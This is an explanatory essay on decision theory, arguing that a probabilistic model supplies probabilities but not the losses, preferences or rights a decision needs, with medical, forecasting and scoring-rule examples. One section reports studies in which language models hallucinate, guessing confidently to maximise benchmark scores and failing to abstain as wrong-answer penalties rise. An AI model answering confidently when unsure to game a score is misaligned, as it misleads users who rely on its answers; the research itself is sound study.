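# Normativity and probability: why a probabilistic model does not by itself select goals, losses, preferences or rights

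## What does a probabilistic model contain, and what else does a decision need?

A probabilistic model is a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes, usually conditional on some evidence. Forecasters use such models for rain, insurers for accidents and hospitals for disease. Their output is descriptive, meaning that it concerns how things are or how likely they are to be so. The people who consult them often have a normative question, about what is good, required or permitted. Philosophers have disputed since the eighteenth century whether descriptive claims can settle normative questions. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, uses separate terms in its central formula for how likely outcomes are and how much they matter.

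Suppose a patient tests positive for a disease. Of every 1,000 patients like this one, 40 have the disease. The test comes back positive for 36 of those 40, and also for 144 of the 960 who are healthy. A positive result therefore puts the patient among 180 people, 36 of whom are ill, and the probability of disease goes from 4% before the test (the prior) to 20% after it (the posterior). Statisticians call this step conditioning on the evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives it in general form:

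$$p(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{p(\text{positive} \mid \text{disease})\; p(\text{disease})}{p(\text{positive})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.04}{0.18} = 0.2$$

Besides the 20% that the model provides, a doctor needs to know what the options are: a drug, an operation, a better test, or waiting. The doctor also needs to judge how bad it would be to treat a healthy patient or miss a sick one, and whose interests count, since relatives and the next person in the queue also have a stake. Some options may be ruled out whatever the numbers are, such as operating on a patient who has refused. A right, in this sense, is a claim that limits what others may do to its holder, even when doing it would improve the expected total outcome.

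### Minimising expected loss

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* splits a decision problem into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can choose, states are the facts the agent is unsure of, and each pairing of an act with a state leads to an outcome. A decision loss puts a number on how bad each act is in each state. For the patient, a doctor might settle on these figures, invented here for illustration:

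| | Disease (0.2) | No disease (0.8) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 5 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 |
| Wait | 50 | 0 | 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10 |

The rule is to multiply probability by loss in each state, add up along the row, and take the act with the lowest total. The University of British Columbia's *Decision theory* slides write it with *y* for the unknown state, *x* for the evidence and *a* for the action:

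$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, L(y, a)$$

The model supplies only *p*(*y* | *x*). Somebody has to choose the loss *L* and the list of actions to minimize over. In the slides' example, surgery on a patient without cancer has a loss of 100 and leaving a cancer in place has a loss of 50, and no number of scans could determine either figure.

The choice still depends on the probabilities. In a worked case on mild cognitive impairment, Gutmann (2025) varies the evidence while keeping the losses fixed, measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted for health). At a prior probability of 5/45, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.0042, lower than the 0.0051 for intervening. Once the evidence raises the probability to 2/3, intervening has the lower expected loss, 0.0209 against 0.0253 for doing nothing. Changing the losses can also change the choice, because it moves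 the probability at which intervening becomes the better option.

A utility function gives a number for how good each outcome is, so it is a decision loss with the sign reversed. Economists maximise expected utility where statisticians minimise expected loss, and the two procedures pick the same action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. A patient who tests negative has a posterior of about 0.5%, and the losses in the table then favour waiting, so the policy here is to treat patients who test positive and not those who test negative. Engineers can also train a policy from examples without estimating *p*(*y* | *x*). Keeping the posterior separate has the advantage, noted in the University of British Columbia slides, that nobody has to relearn it when the loss changes.

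### Where the numbers for utility come from

The usual answer starts from preference, an agent's ranking of options or outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two standard conditions on this ranking. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks *C* at least as high as *B*, and *B* at least as high as *A*, also ranks *C* at least as high as *A*. When both hold over a finite set of options, we can assign the options numbers that reproduce the ranking.

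For the patient's case, though, a ranking of outcomes is not enough, because expected utility also depends on the distances between them. Suppose the loss for leaving the disease untreated were 20 instead of 50. The four outcomes would stay in the same order, from healthy and untreated (best) to ill and untreated (worst), but waiting would now have an expected loss of 4 and would be better than treatment.

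Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure those distances with gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok in between. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, with the odds adjusted until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The procedure uses probabilities to measure preferences, but the result depends on where the traveller becomes indifferent, and a different traveller with the same beliefs about the lottery might have done so at one half.

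The zero and unit of the utility scale are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two travellers may agree on every choice, including choices between lotteries, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Their preferences therefore don't justify adding the two scales together to weigh one traveller's interests against the other's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, comparing utilities between people requires further assumptions.

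A decision also needs a rule for combining probabilities with utilities, which is easy to overlook because it looks like arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", which ranks acts by their probability-weighted average utility. An agent could use a different rule, such as maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad.

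*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good example against maximin. A hundred sheep have drunk contaminated water and will all die without an antidote. With it, about one in a thousand dies. Since all the sheep might die even with the antidote, the worst possible outcome is the same either way. Maximin therefore gives no reason to administer the antidote, and a reason to withhold it if it costs anything. This seems a decisive objection to maximin as a general rule, but it concerns how one ought to use probabilities, so it is already a normative objection. Averaging also has critics, including philosophers who think a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes.

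### Hume's gap and three claims about it

The classic source for the division between description and prescription is David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume complained that writers on morality start by reasoning about what is the case and then move, without notice, to what ought to be. He asked them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it. Readers have since drawn at least three separate claims from this and neighbouring passages: one about logic, one about ranking actions and one about motivation. These claims rest on different arguments and could fail in different ways.

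The logical claim is that no normative conclusion follows from descriptive premises alone. Someone can accept that the patient has a 20% chance of the disease and that the drug cures most people who have it, yet deny without contradiction that the doctor ought to prescribe it. The conclusion follows only with further premises, such as that doctors ought to minimise expected harm and that treatment does so.

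The simplest form of the logical claim, that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, is false. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, retells a counterexample that the logician Arthur Prior published in 1960. The premise that tea-drinking is common in England entails that either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If this either-or sentence is normative, a normative conclusion follows from a descriptive premise. If it is descriptive, then together with another descriptive premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, it entails the normative conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

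Russell's repair uses a standard idea from the logic of obligation, that something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world. A set of premises is descriptive if changing which worlds count as ideal can never make it false. Russell proves that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if that conclusion stays true under every such change. Prior's either-or sentence meets this condition given that tea-drinking is common, because it is then true whichever worlds are ideal. When the premises are the either-or sentence and the claim that tea-drinking is not common, changing which worlds are ideal can make the set false, so it is not descriptive.

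The same exception covers the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is Russell's motivating case for the restriction in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. If the doctor cannot operate, the doctor has no obligation to operate. A descriptive model can therefore rule out an obligation by showing that nobody could meet it. Philosophers have long disputed Hume's law, and Russell lists Philippa Foot and John Searle among those who reject some version of it.

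The theorem establishes less than people often think. Pigden stresses that it does not support the view that value claims lack truth or falsity. Russell proves parallel barriers between past and future and between particular and universal statements, and nobody concludes from these that statements about the future are not factual. The parallel is especially relevant to probabilistic models, because forecasters use past data to predict future events that the data do not entail. The theorem therefore leaves open whether value is a further fact for which a model might have evidence.

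The decision-theoretic claim that probabilities alone do not rank actions is narrower and much harder to dispute. Whatever the probabilities are, we can pick any action and assign it a loss of 0 in every state and every other action a loss of 1. Minimising expected loss then selects the action we picked. Since this works for every action, the probabilities alone favour none of them. The argument assumes nothing about morality and applies to a burglar's decisions as much as a doctor's. It would still hold if someone derived an "ought" from an "is", because the derivation would have to supply a loss function, which a probability such as a 20% chance of disease does not contain.

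The psychological claim is that belief alone does not move anyone to act. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reasoning, whether by "demonstration or probability", can trace causes and effects but cannot make anyone care about them. Learning that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of a person who judges that an antibiotic would cure an infection but feels no pull to take it, because they neither want to be cured nor judge that treatment would be good.

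Hume also used the psychological claim to argue that morals cannot come from reason alone, because morals move people and reason alone does not. That argument appears a few pages before his complaint about "is" and "ought", which probably helps explain why later readers blend the two.

The psychological claim is the most open to doubt of the three. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes rationalists who hold that some beliefs, such as the belief that one is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam, can produce a desire without serving any desire the person already had. David Lewis later gave a formal argument against one way of tying desire to belief. But even if the rationalists are right about beliefs about obligation, it doesn't follow that the belief that a patient has a 20% chance of a disease can produce a desire in the same way.

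### When one action is best in every state

A decision needs no probabilities when one action dominates the others, meaning that it is at least as good as every alternative in every state and better in some. If the patient's drug had been free, painless and without side effects, the doctor could have prescribed it without looking at the test.

Dominance still requires a ranking of outcomes, and changing the ranking can change which option dominates. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects are interrogated separately. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. A suspect who cares only about their own sentence does better by confessing, serving five years instead of eight if the partner confesses and none instead of one if the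 partner stays silent. A suspect who wants to minimise the combined sentence does better by staying silent, since the total is eight years instead of ten if the partner confesses and two instead of eight if the partner stays silent. These two kinds of suspect may hold exactly the same beliefs about the partner but differ over whose years in prison count.

The states must also not depend on the act. The textbook gives the example of a student who divides the future into "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that not studying is more fun either way, and wrongly concludes that studying is pointless. A patient could make the same mistake by dividing the future into "I recover" and "I don't" and skipping a treatment because it is unpleasant either way.

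In a harder case, the act gives evidence about the state but does not cause it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with a perfect record has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. An open box beside it holds $1,000. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, yet people who take only the closed box end up richer. Buchak's *Decision Theory* sets out both sides of the dispute, which is partly about what counts as independence between an act and a state.

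### Predicting and deciding

Newcomb's problem, in which an agent reasons about a forecast of their own choice, raises the question of how predicting an action relates to choosing it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes the two by the reasons that bear on each. A tennis player may predict a loss because the opponent is stronger, or may decide to lose, perhaps to save strength for later. In both cases the player expects to lose, but the prediction rests on evidence that the loss is likely, while the decision rests on considerations that seem to count in favour of losing.

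A prediction is not a decision, however much evidence supports it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in someone's brain and say it will make the person go for a walk at lunchtime. The person believes them and predicts the walk. To walk intentionally, the person still has to decide to go, by finding a reason to walk. Likewise, a model trained on hospital records might give a 90% probability that a doctor will prescribe a drug to a patient. That figure describes the doctor's habits. If the doctor prescribed the drug *because* of the figure, the doctor would not have considered whether the drug was worth its side effects.

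Buchak reports that Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi each argue that agents cannot assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between. Hieronymi thinks we can distinguish prediction from decision without isolating them from each other. A person can be certain that they will marry their partner, on the same grounds as their best friend is, and still have to decide whether to do so. People also often use predictions about themselves when they decide. For example, a doctor who expects to be too tired to monitor a risky treatment properly has a reason to choose a safer one, if the doctor cares what happens to the patient.

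## How can the same probabilities recommend different actions?

Suppose the doctor of the patient with a 20% chance of disease can only treat or wait. Write $c_{FP}$ for the cost of treating a healthy patient (a false positive) and $c_{FN}$ for the cost of leaving an ill one untreated (a false negative), and let the two correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is $p$, treating has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and waiting has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Treating is better when its expected cost is lower:

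$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless treatment, the treatment threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the doctor should treat. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the doctor should wait. Two doctors could therefore agree on everything in the patient's file, including the 20% probability of disease, and still disagree about whether to treat because they weigh the two errors differently.

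Correct decisions usually involve some loss too, because even a patient who needs the drug suffers its side effects. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) therefore assigns a loss to every combination of prediction and truth. With two options, the same threshold formula applies if we count only the extra loss from each error compared with the correct decision in the same state. With the losses tabulated earlier for this patient, $c_{FN}$ is 50 − 10 = 40 and $c_{FP}$ is 5 − 0 = 5, so the threshold is 5/45, or about 11%. Lowering the loss for an untreated case from 50 to 20 raises the threshold to 33%, which is why that change made waiting the better choice.

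### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Many patients could say at what risk they would want a biopsy, though few could say how many unnecessary biopsies would be as bad as one missed cancer. The formula can then be used in reverse, to work out the relative harms from the threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at his threshold are 0.2 to 0.8, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another man might dread the biopsy more and set his threshold at 40%. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that both patients and clinicians can differ in this way.

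Thresholds also depend on facts, such as how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of causing a serious side effect, such as a stroke. For someone who thinks the two are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when a tenth of their heart attack risk is more than 1%, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug halved that risk, the threshold would fall to 2%. With the original drug, the threshold would rise to 20% for a patient who thought the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack. A clinical trial could establish how much the drug reduces the risk, but not how bad a stroke is compared with a heart attack.

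The costs even determine whether a test is worth using. Decision curve analysis, a method for evaluating medical tests and models, gives a test credit for each ill patient it finds and subtracts something for each healthy patient it sends to treatment. The amount subtracted depends on the threshold probability $p_t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

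Of the 1,000 patients who took the test in our example, 36 who were ill and 144 who were healthy tested positive. At a threshold of 1/11, treating everyone who tests positive has a net benefit of 0.036 − 0.144 × 0.1 = 0.0216. That is better than treating nobody, which scores 0, or treating everybody, which scores −0.056. At a threshold of 50%, with the test's accuracy unchanged, treating those who test positive scores 0.036 − 0.144 = −0.108, so the doctor would do better to treat nobody.

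### One distribution, four forecasts

The same thing happens when someone asks for a single number. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many extra days a patient will stay after an operation, and a model gives a probability of 0.4 to no extra days, 0.3 to one day and 0.3 to ten days. The best forecast depends on how the hospital counts errors. Squared error multiplies the size of the miss by itself. Absolute error counts the days by which the forecast misses. Zero-one loss is 0 for an exact hit and 1 for anything else. A hospital that is short of beds might instead count each day of underestimate as nine times as bad as a day of overestimate. The table gives the expected loss of four forecasts under each of these:

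| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Zero-one loss | Underestimates count 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days (mode) | 30.3 | 3.3 | **0.6** | 29.7 |
| 1 day (median) | 24.7 | **3.1** | 0.7 | 24.7 |
| 3.3 days (mean) | **19.4** | 4.0 | 1.0 | 20.1 |
| 10 days (90% quantile) | 64.3 | 6.7 | 0.7 | **6.7** |

Each loss has a different optimal forecast. The mean, 3.3 days, minimises squared error, but it is the only forecast in the table that is certain to be wrong, because no patient can stay for 3.3 days under this model.

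The last column leads to a 90% quantile because raising the forecast reduces the expected loss until the true value has a 90% chance of being below it. Each unit of increase adds one unit of loss if the true value is below the forecast and removes nine if it is above, so the two effects balance when the probability of being below is 9/(9 + 1). The treatment threshold comes from the same calculation, with needless treatments in place of overestimates and missed cases in place of underestimates. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best forecast is the 50% quantile, or median.

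A forecaster who doesn't know the loss can't know which number to give. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that anyone requesting a point forecast (a single number) must first disclose the scoring function or name the target, such as the mean or a particular quantile. His example is a simulated asset whose value changes sharply from day to day. A statistician who knows how the simulation works forecasts the true mean each day, while an optimist always says 5 and a pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and by far the lowest error as a percentage of the true value. The optimist has the lowest error as a percentage of the forecast.

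The pessimist's scores don't show that he understands the asset better, because the statistician reported a mean, which is the best forecast under only one of the four scores. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who has the same information as the statistician but learns the scoring function beforehand. Mr. Bayes ties with the statistician on squared error and beats all three other forecasters on every other score. On absolute error, for instance, he gives the median, which is a little under half the mean, and his average error is 0.86.

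Naming a target works only if some scoring function rewards forecasters for reporting it. Means and quantiles have such functions. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the variance and the mode among the targets that generally lack one. Zero-one loss identifies the mode in the hospital example because only three values are possible. If the length of stay could be any number of hours and minutes, every forecast would have almost no chance of being exactly right.

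### Penalties for wrong answers

Language models face a similar choice whenever they are unsure of an answer. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper attributes the persistence of such plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way and the tenth gives at most partial credit for "I don't know".

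Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right should then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from giving it, which is more than 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With *t* = 0 the penalty disappears, and we are back to guessing every time.

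Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is therefore more accurate, but if a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, these figures imply that GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points.

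Choosing the size of the penalty requires judging how useful an answer is, which the 2026 paper calls "context specific and subjective". Its example is that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the capacity of a lift. The paper also notes that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes: a right answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any penalty above zero, and so with any threshold between 0 and 100%. As with the patient, we need to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order, to make a decision.

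### Do language models respond to the penalties?

A perfect test-taker would answer fewer questions as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. In a 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all had negative scores, so each would have done better by answering nothing.

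*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models responded even less to penalties. It tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, a model should be more than 99% sure before it answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting over 10% of answers wrong.

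These failures could have two causes. The models' confidence estimates might be inaccurate, or they might be accurate enough but not guide the models' decisions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried to separate the two by asking models how confident they were, then applying the correct threshold to that figure themselves to decide whether an answer should be given. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to almost exactly 0, the score for never answering. So the confidence figures contained useful information that the models' own decisions didn't use. But none of the ten scored above 0, because their confidence was also far too high, and a decision rule with the right loss can still do badly if the probabilities are wrong.

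Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, suggests that some apparent caution is a response to the prompt's wording. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated how likely their answer was to be right. The larger models in the study by Kalai and colleagues did somewhat better, so size may be part of the reason. Still, a high abstention rate on its own is poor evidence that a model is responding to the penalty.

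Training with a penalty has a much bigger effect than mentioning one. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of one small model on logic puzzles, changing only the penalty for a wrong answer. The copy trained with no penalty answered everything and got about 15% wrong. Copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 got under 2% wrong and abstained mostly on the hard puzzles. None was best under every penalty. When scored with no penalty, the copy trained without one got 0.84, the highest of all. When scored with a penalty of 20, it got −2.36, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 got 0.56.

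The copy trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything, and it did worse than the copy trained with 10 even when both were scored with a penalty of 20. Training a model on a loss does not guarantee that it will learn the behaviour that minimises that loss.

### Defaults are choices too

Much software gives an answer even when nobody has specified a loss. A program that sorts cases into two classes usually picks the more probable one, which sets the threshold at 50% and treats the two errors as equally bad. This is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, though the library's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that it is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". In its example, accepting a bad borrower costs a bank five times as much as turning away a good one. The bank should therefore refuse anyone whose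 chance of being a bad borrower is above 1/6, or about 17%, but the default setting would give the loan to an applicant with a 20% chance.

*ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* evaluates a test for MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, using a 50% threshold that it calls neutral. The study notes that this threshold gives equal weight to missing MRSA and to wrongly reporting it, and that it isn't meant as a rule for treatment. That seems a fair use of a default, since a fixed threshold lets readers compare one test with another and does no harm as long as doctors don't take it as advice. But weighting the two errors equally is still a judgement about how bad each one is, and a doctor who thought an untreated MRSA infection much worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics would have to reject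 it.

With more than two options, the same default is to return the most likely answer. This minimises zero-one loss, under which all wrong answers are equally bad. For our patient the most likely state is "healthy", and if a program reported only this, a doctor whose threshold is 9% would not see the 20%.

Squared error also contains a judgement about how bad different errors are. If a hospital uses it to forecast lengths of stay, a miss of ten days counts as much as a hundred misses of one day. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally, so an empty bed counts as much as a patient without one. What it means to treat errors equally also depends on the scale, and statisticians often take square roots of skewed data before they analyse it. For stays of 0, 1 and 10 days, minimising squared error gives a forecast of about 3.7 days, while minimising it on the square roots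 and converting back gives about 1.9 days.

Professions differ in how they score forecasts. Gneiting found that 58 of the 63 papers with forecasts in the 2008 volume of the *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error. In one of the business surveys that Gneiting cites, 10% of respondents used squared error and 52% used the error as a percentage of the true value. Gneiting guesses that businesses like percentages because they mostly forecast quantities that can't be negative, such as sales and costs. But the pessimist won by a wide margin on percentage error, and Mr. Bayes could do best on it only by forecasting practically zero every day. A firm that judges its analysts by percentage error is therefore rewarding them for predicting low sales.

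A forecaster can avoid choosing a loss for other people by publishing the whole probability distribution, so that users can apply their own losses. Gneiting thinks forecasts should ideally take this form. But anyone who acts on the distribution still has to choose a loss.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Even if people can choose the loss, rationality may still require them to use probabilities in a particular way. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result of this kind about policies, which statisticians call decision rules. Each rule has an expected loss in each state of the world. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has an expected loss that is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one.

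Take the test for our patient's disease, which is positive for 90% of ill people and 15% of healthy ones, and let a needless treatment cost 1 and a missed case 10. There are four simple rules:

| Rule | Expected loss if healthy | Expected loss if ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10 |
| Treat those who test positive | 0.15 | 1 |
| Treat everybody | 1 | 0 |
| Treat those who test negative | 0.85 | 9 |

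The last rule is inadmissible, because treating those who test positive is better in both states. The other three are admissible, and each is a *Bayes rule*, which minimises expected loss for some prior probability of disease. Treating nobody is best if the prior is below about 1.6%, treating those who test positive is best from there up to about 46%, and treating everybody is best above that.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states Wald's theorem that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of Bayes rules. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches a geometric reason. With two possible states, each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in those states. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points. The admissible rules lie on the lower edge of this area, where reducing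 the loss in one state means increasing it in the other. A straight line can touch the edge at any such point without crossing it, and the slope of the line corresponds to a prior.

The conditions roughly require that the set of possible states is not too large and that losses don't change abruptly. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that without them some admissible rules are not Bayes rules. A Bayes rule can also be inadmissible if its prior gives some states a probability of zero, because how badly the rule does in those states then doesn't count. Wald and later statisticians widened the notion of a Bayes rule for problems where the conditions fail. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes several of these extensions.

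The theorem is a strong argument for acting *as if* one had a prior and minimised expected loss, at least for anyone who accepts averaging over the evidence they might have seen. It doesn't determine which prior to have or, in the example, whether to treat nobody, treat everybody or follow the test.

Wald's theorem also takes the loss as given. Admissibility is defined by expected loss, so a rule is admissible only relative to some loss. A poisoner who wanted healthy people to take the drug and ill people to go without it would reverse the signs in the table. Treating those who test negative would then be better in both states than treating those who test positive, and the theorem would apply to the poisoner's decisions as it does to the doctor's.

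## Are the probabilities themselves free of value judgements?

People choose the losses, but they also build the model that supplies the probabilities. In building it, they choose data, categories, variables and a way of measuring error. Some philosophers argue that these choices bring value judgements into the probabilities themselves.

### Norms for beliefs

Probabilities have norms, but these differ from norms about outcomes. The simplest is coherence, which requires probabilities to obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease and a 90% chance of not having it. They should be willing to pay 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient is ill, and 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient is healthy. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay $1, so the buyer loses 10 cents whether or not the patient is ill, a guaranteed loss that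 philosophers call a Dutch book.

Another norm is to update on evidence by conditioning, as the doctor did when moving from 4% to 20% after the positive test. Calibration requires that about 20% of the patients who receive a forecast of 20% turn out to be ill. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a doctor who ignored the test and gave everyone 4% would also be calibrated. Accuracy requires high probabilities for what is true and low probabilities for what is false.

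None of these norms concerns what the believer does with the belief. A poisoner needs accurate estimates of who is ill as much as a doctor does, and violates no norm of belief by using them to kill. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, note that some people read models of Bayesian updating as rules for how agents should revise their beliefs. They also compare descriptive models to a map, which doesn't determine where a traveller should go but is useful once she knows. Likewise, the norm of believing accurately doesn't determine whether the doctor should treat, or even which facts are worth finding out.

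It is also unclear whether the norms are wholly free of practical concerns. The Dutch book argument appeals to losing money, which seems different from believing something false. As Sterkenburg recounts in *Values in Machine Learning*, some philosophers therefore defend coherence by appeal to accuracy alone. But this requires a measure of accuracy, and critics reply that choosing one is partly a practical matter.

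### The Brier score and the log score

Statisticians measure the accuracy of probabilities with scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters expect the best score from reporting the probabilities they actually hold, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the reported probability of disease and $y$ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The log score, also called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better under both rules.

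If the forecaster believes that the probability is $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The reported probability $q$ affects the expected squared error only through $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. The expected log score is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only when $q = p$. Both scores therefore reward honest reports, but absolute error, $|q-y|$, does not. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 20% expects an absolute error of $0.2 + 0.6q$ and minimises it by reporting 0.

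Two scoring rules that both reward honest probabilities can still rank two imperfect models differently. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 2% risk of a disease and the other half have a 50% risk. Model A gives the high-risk group the correct 50% but the low-risk group only 0.1%. Model B gives the low-risk group the correct 2% but the high-risk group only 40%.

| | Low-risk group | High-risk group | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
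|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2% | 50% | 0.1348 | 0.3956 |
| Model A | 0.1% | 50% | **0.1350** | 0.4161 |
| Model B | 2% | 40% | 0.1398 | **0.4058** |

The true risks get the best score in both columns, as they must under any strictly proper rule. But if the clinic has to choose between A and B, it would choose A by the Brier score and B by the log score. Collecting more data won't resolve the disagreement, because the average scores will only get closer to the figures in the table. Statisticians call a set of models misspecified when it doesn't contain the truth, which is probably the usual situation in practice.

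The scores disagree because they weight decisions differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes an elementary score that gives the loss of someone who acts on a forecast at a particular threshold, such as the treatment thresholds discussed earlier. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score averages these losses equally over all thresholds, while log loss gives a threshold $c$ the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 101 at 1% and 4 at 50%.

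With a threshold of 1%, the clinic should treat everyone, but model A would lead it to leave the low-risk group untreated. With a threshold of 45%, it should treat the high-risk group, but model B would lead it to treat nobody. The log score gives more weight to mistakes like A's.

The difference is especially large for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two scores for an event with a true probability of 0.1%. Forecasts of 0.01% and 0.19% miss by the same amount, so the Brier score penalises them equally. The log score penalises the underestimate more than five times as much as the overestimate, measured against a perfect forecast.

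Designers can also adjust the weights deliberately. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a family of scores for AI agents that forecast whether they will complete a task. Two parameters determine how heavily the score penalises overconfidence relative to underconfidence, and honest reporting remains the best strategy under every score in the family.

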